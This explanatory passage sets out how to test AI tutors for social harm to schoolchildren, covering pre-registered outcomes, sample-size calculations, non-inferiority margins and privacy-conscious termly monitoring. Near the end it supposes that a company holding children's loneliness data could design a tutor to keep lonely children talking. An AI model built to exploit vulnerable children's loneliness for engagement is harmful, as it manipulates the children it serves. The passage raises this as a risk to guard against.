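The trial should last for years, preferably through the move to secondary school, when children have to make friends among strangers. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, call for longer follow-up and for measures of how well schools carry out a program. They also note that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish their findings. A long trial would therefore be more useful for testing how many hours children can spend alone than for testing one company's product.

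Researchers should publish their choice of main outcomes and their analysis plan before the trial starts. With 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company or a critic could then publicize whichever result suits them. Researchers should, for example, decide in advance whether to use a single belonging question or a six-item index.

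A study could reasonably use two main outcomes, how children do on a filmed task with children they don't know and the share of children with no mutual friendship. The task would show whether social skills carry over to new people, and the friendship measure would show harm to a minority that an average might hide. Self-ratings could still be useful as secondary outcomes.

### How many schools it would take

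Because students at the same school resemble one another, the calculation needs the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of all variation in an outcome that lies between schools. For two equal groups of schools, the standard approximation is:

Schools per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ students per school] ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five.

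Take 50 students per school, an ICC of 0.05, and an effect of 0.10 SD:

1. The part in square brackets is 0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 50 = 0.069.
2. The part before it is 2 × 2.8² = 15.68.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.082, and dividing by 0.10² gives about 108 schools per group.

The trial therefore needs about 216 schools and 10,800 students, or 50 students per school. Testing more students at each school would not reduce the number of schools much. With 100 students per school, the trial would still need about 187 schools, and with an unlimited number it would need 157, because the differences between schools remain.

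Good data from before the trial help much more. If children's earlier scores and other baseline information explain half the variation both between schools and within them, the trial needs half as many schools.

| Effect to detect | Schools in two groups, no baseline data | Schools if baseline data explain half the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | About 54 | About 28 |
| 0.10 SD | About 216 | About 108 |
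| 0.05 SD | About 866 | About 433 |

Adding a third group of the same size would raise the middle row from 216 schools to about 324, or 162 with good baseline data. The number also depends on the ICC, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 in the American trial of cooperative lessons. Across that range, the two-group trial would need between 124 and 401 schools. An unreliable questionnaire also raises the number. On a scale with a reliability of 0.58, like the adolescents' peer-problems scale in Germany, a true loss of 0.10 SD would appear as about 0.076 SD, and detecting it would take about 370 schools.

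A trial with 20 schools, ten in each group, is far easier to arrange. With the same assumptions and no baseline data, it could reliably detect only a loss of about 0.33 SD or more. It would miss a true loss of 0.10 SD about six times in seven. If the two groups had identical average scores at the end, the plausible range for the true effect would still run from a loss of 0.23 SD to a gain of 0.23 SD. A loss that large would move a child in the middle of a group of 100 down about nine places, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a trial of this size should not reassure a parent.

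### The largest loss one would accept

An ordinary trial tests for any difference, but a school considering AI tutors may be more interested in whether it can rule out serious harm. To test that, researchers set a *non-inferiority margin* before the trial, the largest loss they would accept. The new timetable passes only if the whole plausible range of results is better than that loss.

In the invented results below, a loss of more than 0.10 standard deviations is unacceptable, so a plausible range that extends below −0.10 does not rule out an unacceptable loss.

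| Trial | Estimated change in social skills | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 schools | −0.02 SD | −0.09 to +0.05 | Passes |
| 216 schools | −0.08 SD | −0.15 to −0.01 | Some loss, possibly too large |
| 216 schools | −0.20 SD | −0.27 to −0.13 | Unacceptable loss |
| 20 schools | 0.00 SD | −0.23 to +0.23 | Does not settle the question |

If AI tutoring causes no social harm, a trial with 216 schools has about an 80% chance of showing that any harm is below the limit of 0.10 SD. If it causes a small, acceptable harm of 0.05 SD, the trial needs about 866 schools for the same chance, because the gap between the true harm and the limit is half as large.

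The margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss, is a value judgement that statistics cannot settle. On Jackson's figures, a fall of 0.10 SD in ninth graders' behaviour would mean about 160 fewer graduates a year in a district with 10,000 students per grade. Some parents might accept that risk for much faster progress in mathematics, while others would accept no risk at all. Parents and schools should help set the margin, because a company selling the software benefits from a wide one.

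A trial can also pass too easily if students hardly use the software. Researchers should set a minimum number of hours that students spend alone with the software, and treat a trial that falls short as a failed test rather than a pass. An average can also hide harm concentrated in a few children. If one child in ten loses 0.5 SD and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 0.05 SD, well within the margin.

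### What one school could track each term

NGA (2026), which represents school governors, reports that by 2029 the government will expect every school in England to collect some of this information by monitoring children's sense of belonging and engagement. Some schools already do. Nuffield Foundation's *School climate and pupil belonging, attendance and achievement* describes a chain of English schools that surveyed more than 20,000 pupils in 2024–25 and can link their answers to attendance and test scores.

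A school that uses AI tutors could keep a short record each term:

| What to record | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|
| One belonging question, plus the four loneliness questions for children of 10 or older | A child gives a worrying answer two terms in a row |
| Which classmates each child works or plays with | A child names nobody, or nobody names the child |
| Minutes on the software, and minutes of work with classmates in a few observed lessons | The software takes more time than the timetable allows |
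| Absences, and where and when fights or bullying happen | Incidents increase relative to the time children spend together |

The record should begin at least two terms before the software arrives, because the old lessons can't be observed afterwards. A nearby school with ordinary lessons could collect the same information, which would help to separate the effect of the software from that of a bad winter or a new head teacher. But a comparison of two schools cannot show cause, and results from small groups vary a lot. In a school of 100 students, the belonging figure moves by six percentage points if six students change their minds.

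Counts of minutes, absences and mutual friendships are safer than survey answers for judging a switch to solitary lessons. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 76% of 15-year-olds feel they belong at school, on average across member countries. But reference bias makes comparisons between schools doubtful, and the switch may also change the standard that students within one school use when they answer. The survey answers are still useful for finding a child who needs someone to talk to.

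An anonymous survey protects students' privacy and may get franker answers, but nobody can follow up when a student reports having no friends. A school could instead give each child a code and let one trusted member of staff keep the list that connects codes to names. Children should know before they answer who might read their replies.

Friendship lists are more intrusive, because they contain information about children who refused to take part. Removing the names does not fully protect children's privacy, because anyone who knows a class of 24 may recognize the one boy on its friendship map with no lines leading to him. Schools should never show such a map to students, and should delete the lists once staff have acted on them.

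The software company should not receive any of these records. It may already hold logs of what each child finds difficult and when the child gives up, and some students tell school chatbots about their private lives. A company that also knew which children were lonely could design a tutor to keep those children talking. A small school that cannot keep friendship lists safe could instead ask an adult to watch for who sits alone during lunch breaks for a week.
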